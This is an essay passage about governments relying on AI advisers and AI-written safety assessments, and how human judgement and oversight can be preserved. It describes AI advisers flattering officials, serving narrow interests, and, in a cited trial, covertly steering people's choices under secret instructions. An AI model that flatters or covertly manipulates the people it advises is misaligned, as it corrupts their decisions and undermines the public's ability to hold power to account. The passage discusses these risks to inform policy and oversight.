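When officials use AI to save time, most of the savings may come from not checking its work. Suppose an AI writes a 300-page assessment of a new model in an hour, and experts need three weeks to check it. A government that skips the check gains three weeks, but the AI has then in effect decided whether the model is safe, a decision that people were supposed to make.

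Several of the dangers that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe support this objection. An AI adviser might tell politicians what they already believe, or help them pursue their own interests at the public's expense. If only a few leaders had access to the best advice, others would struggle to hold them to account. The adviser may also come from a company the government is trying to restrain. In the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people usually chose the option that their AI agents had secret instructions to favour.

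MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people can shape AI advisers if they start early. Developers could train the advisers to challenge users and refuse to help with power grabs, and could make them available to opposition parties and the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect competition to favour honest AI because users will prefer it. This argument is less convincing, since training an AI to win people's approval can teach it to flatter them.

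Refusing AI's help wouldn't protect human judgement. Officials without good AI may be unable to keep up with the companies they oversee, and would then have to take the companies' word for what is safe. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the most powerful models.

People can keep more of the judgement for themselves by deciding in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Legislators could take their time deciding what should happen at that point, and AI could help gather evidence that it had been reached. The measurement might still be disputed, as Anthropic's acceleration threshold was, but officials could check it faster than a 300-page argument. They may not have long to agree on a trigger, because by a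 similar measure AI was already doing more than a quarter of Anthropic's own research by August 2026.
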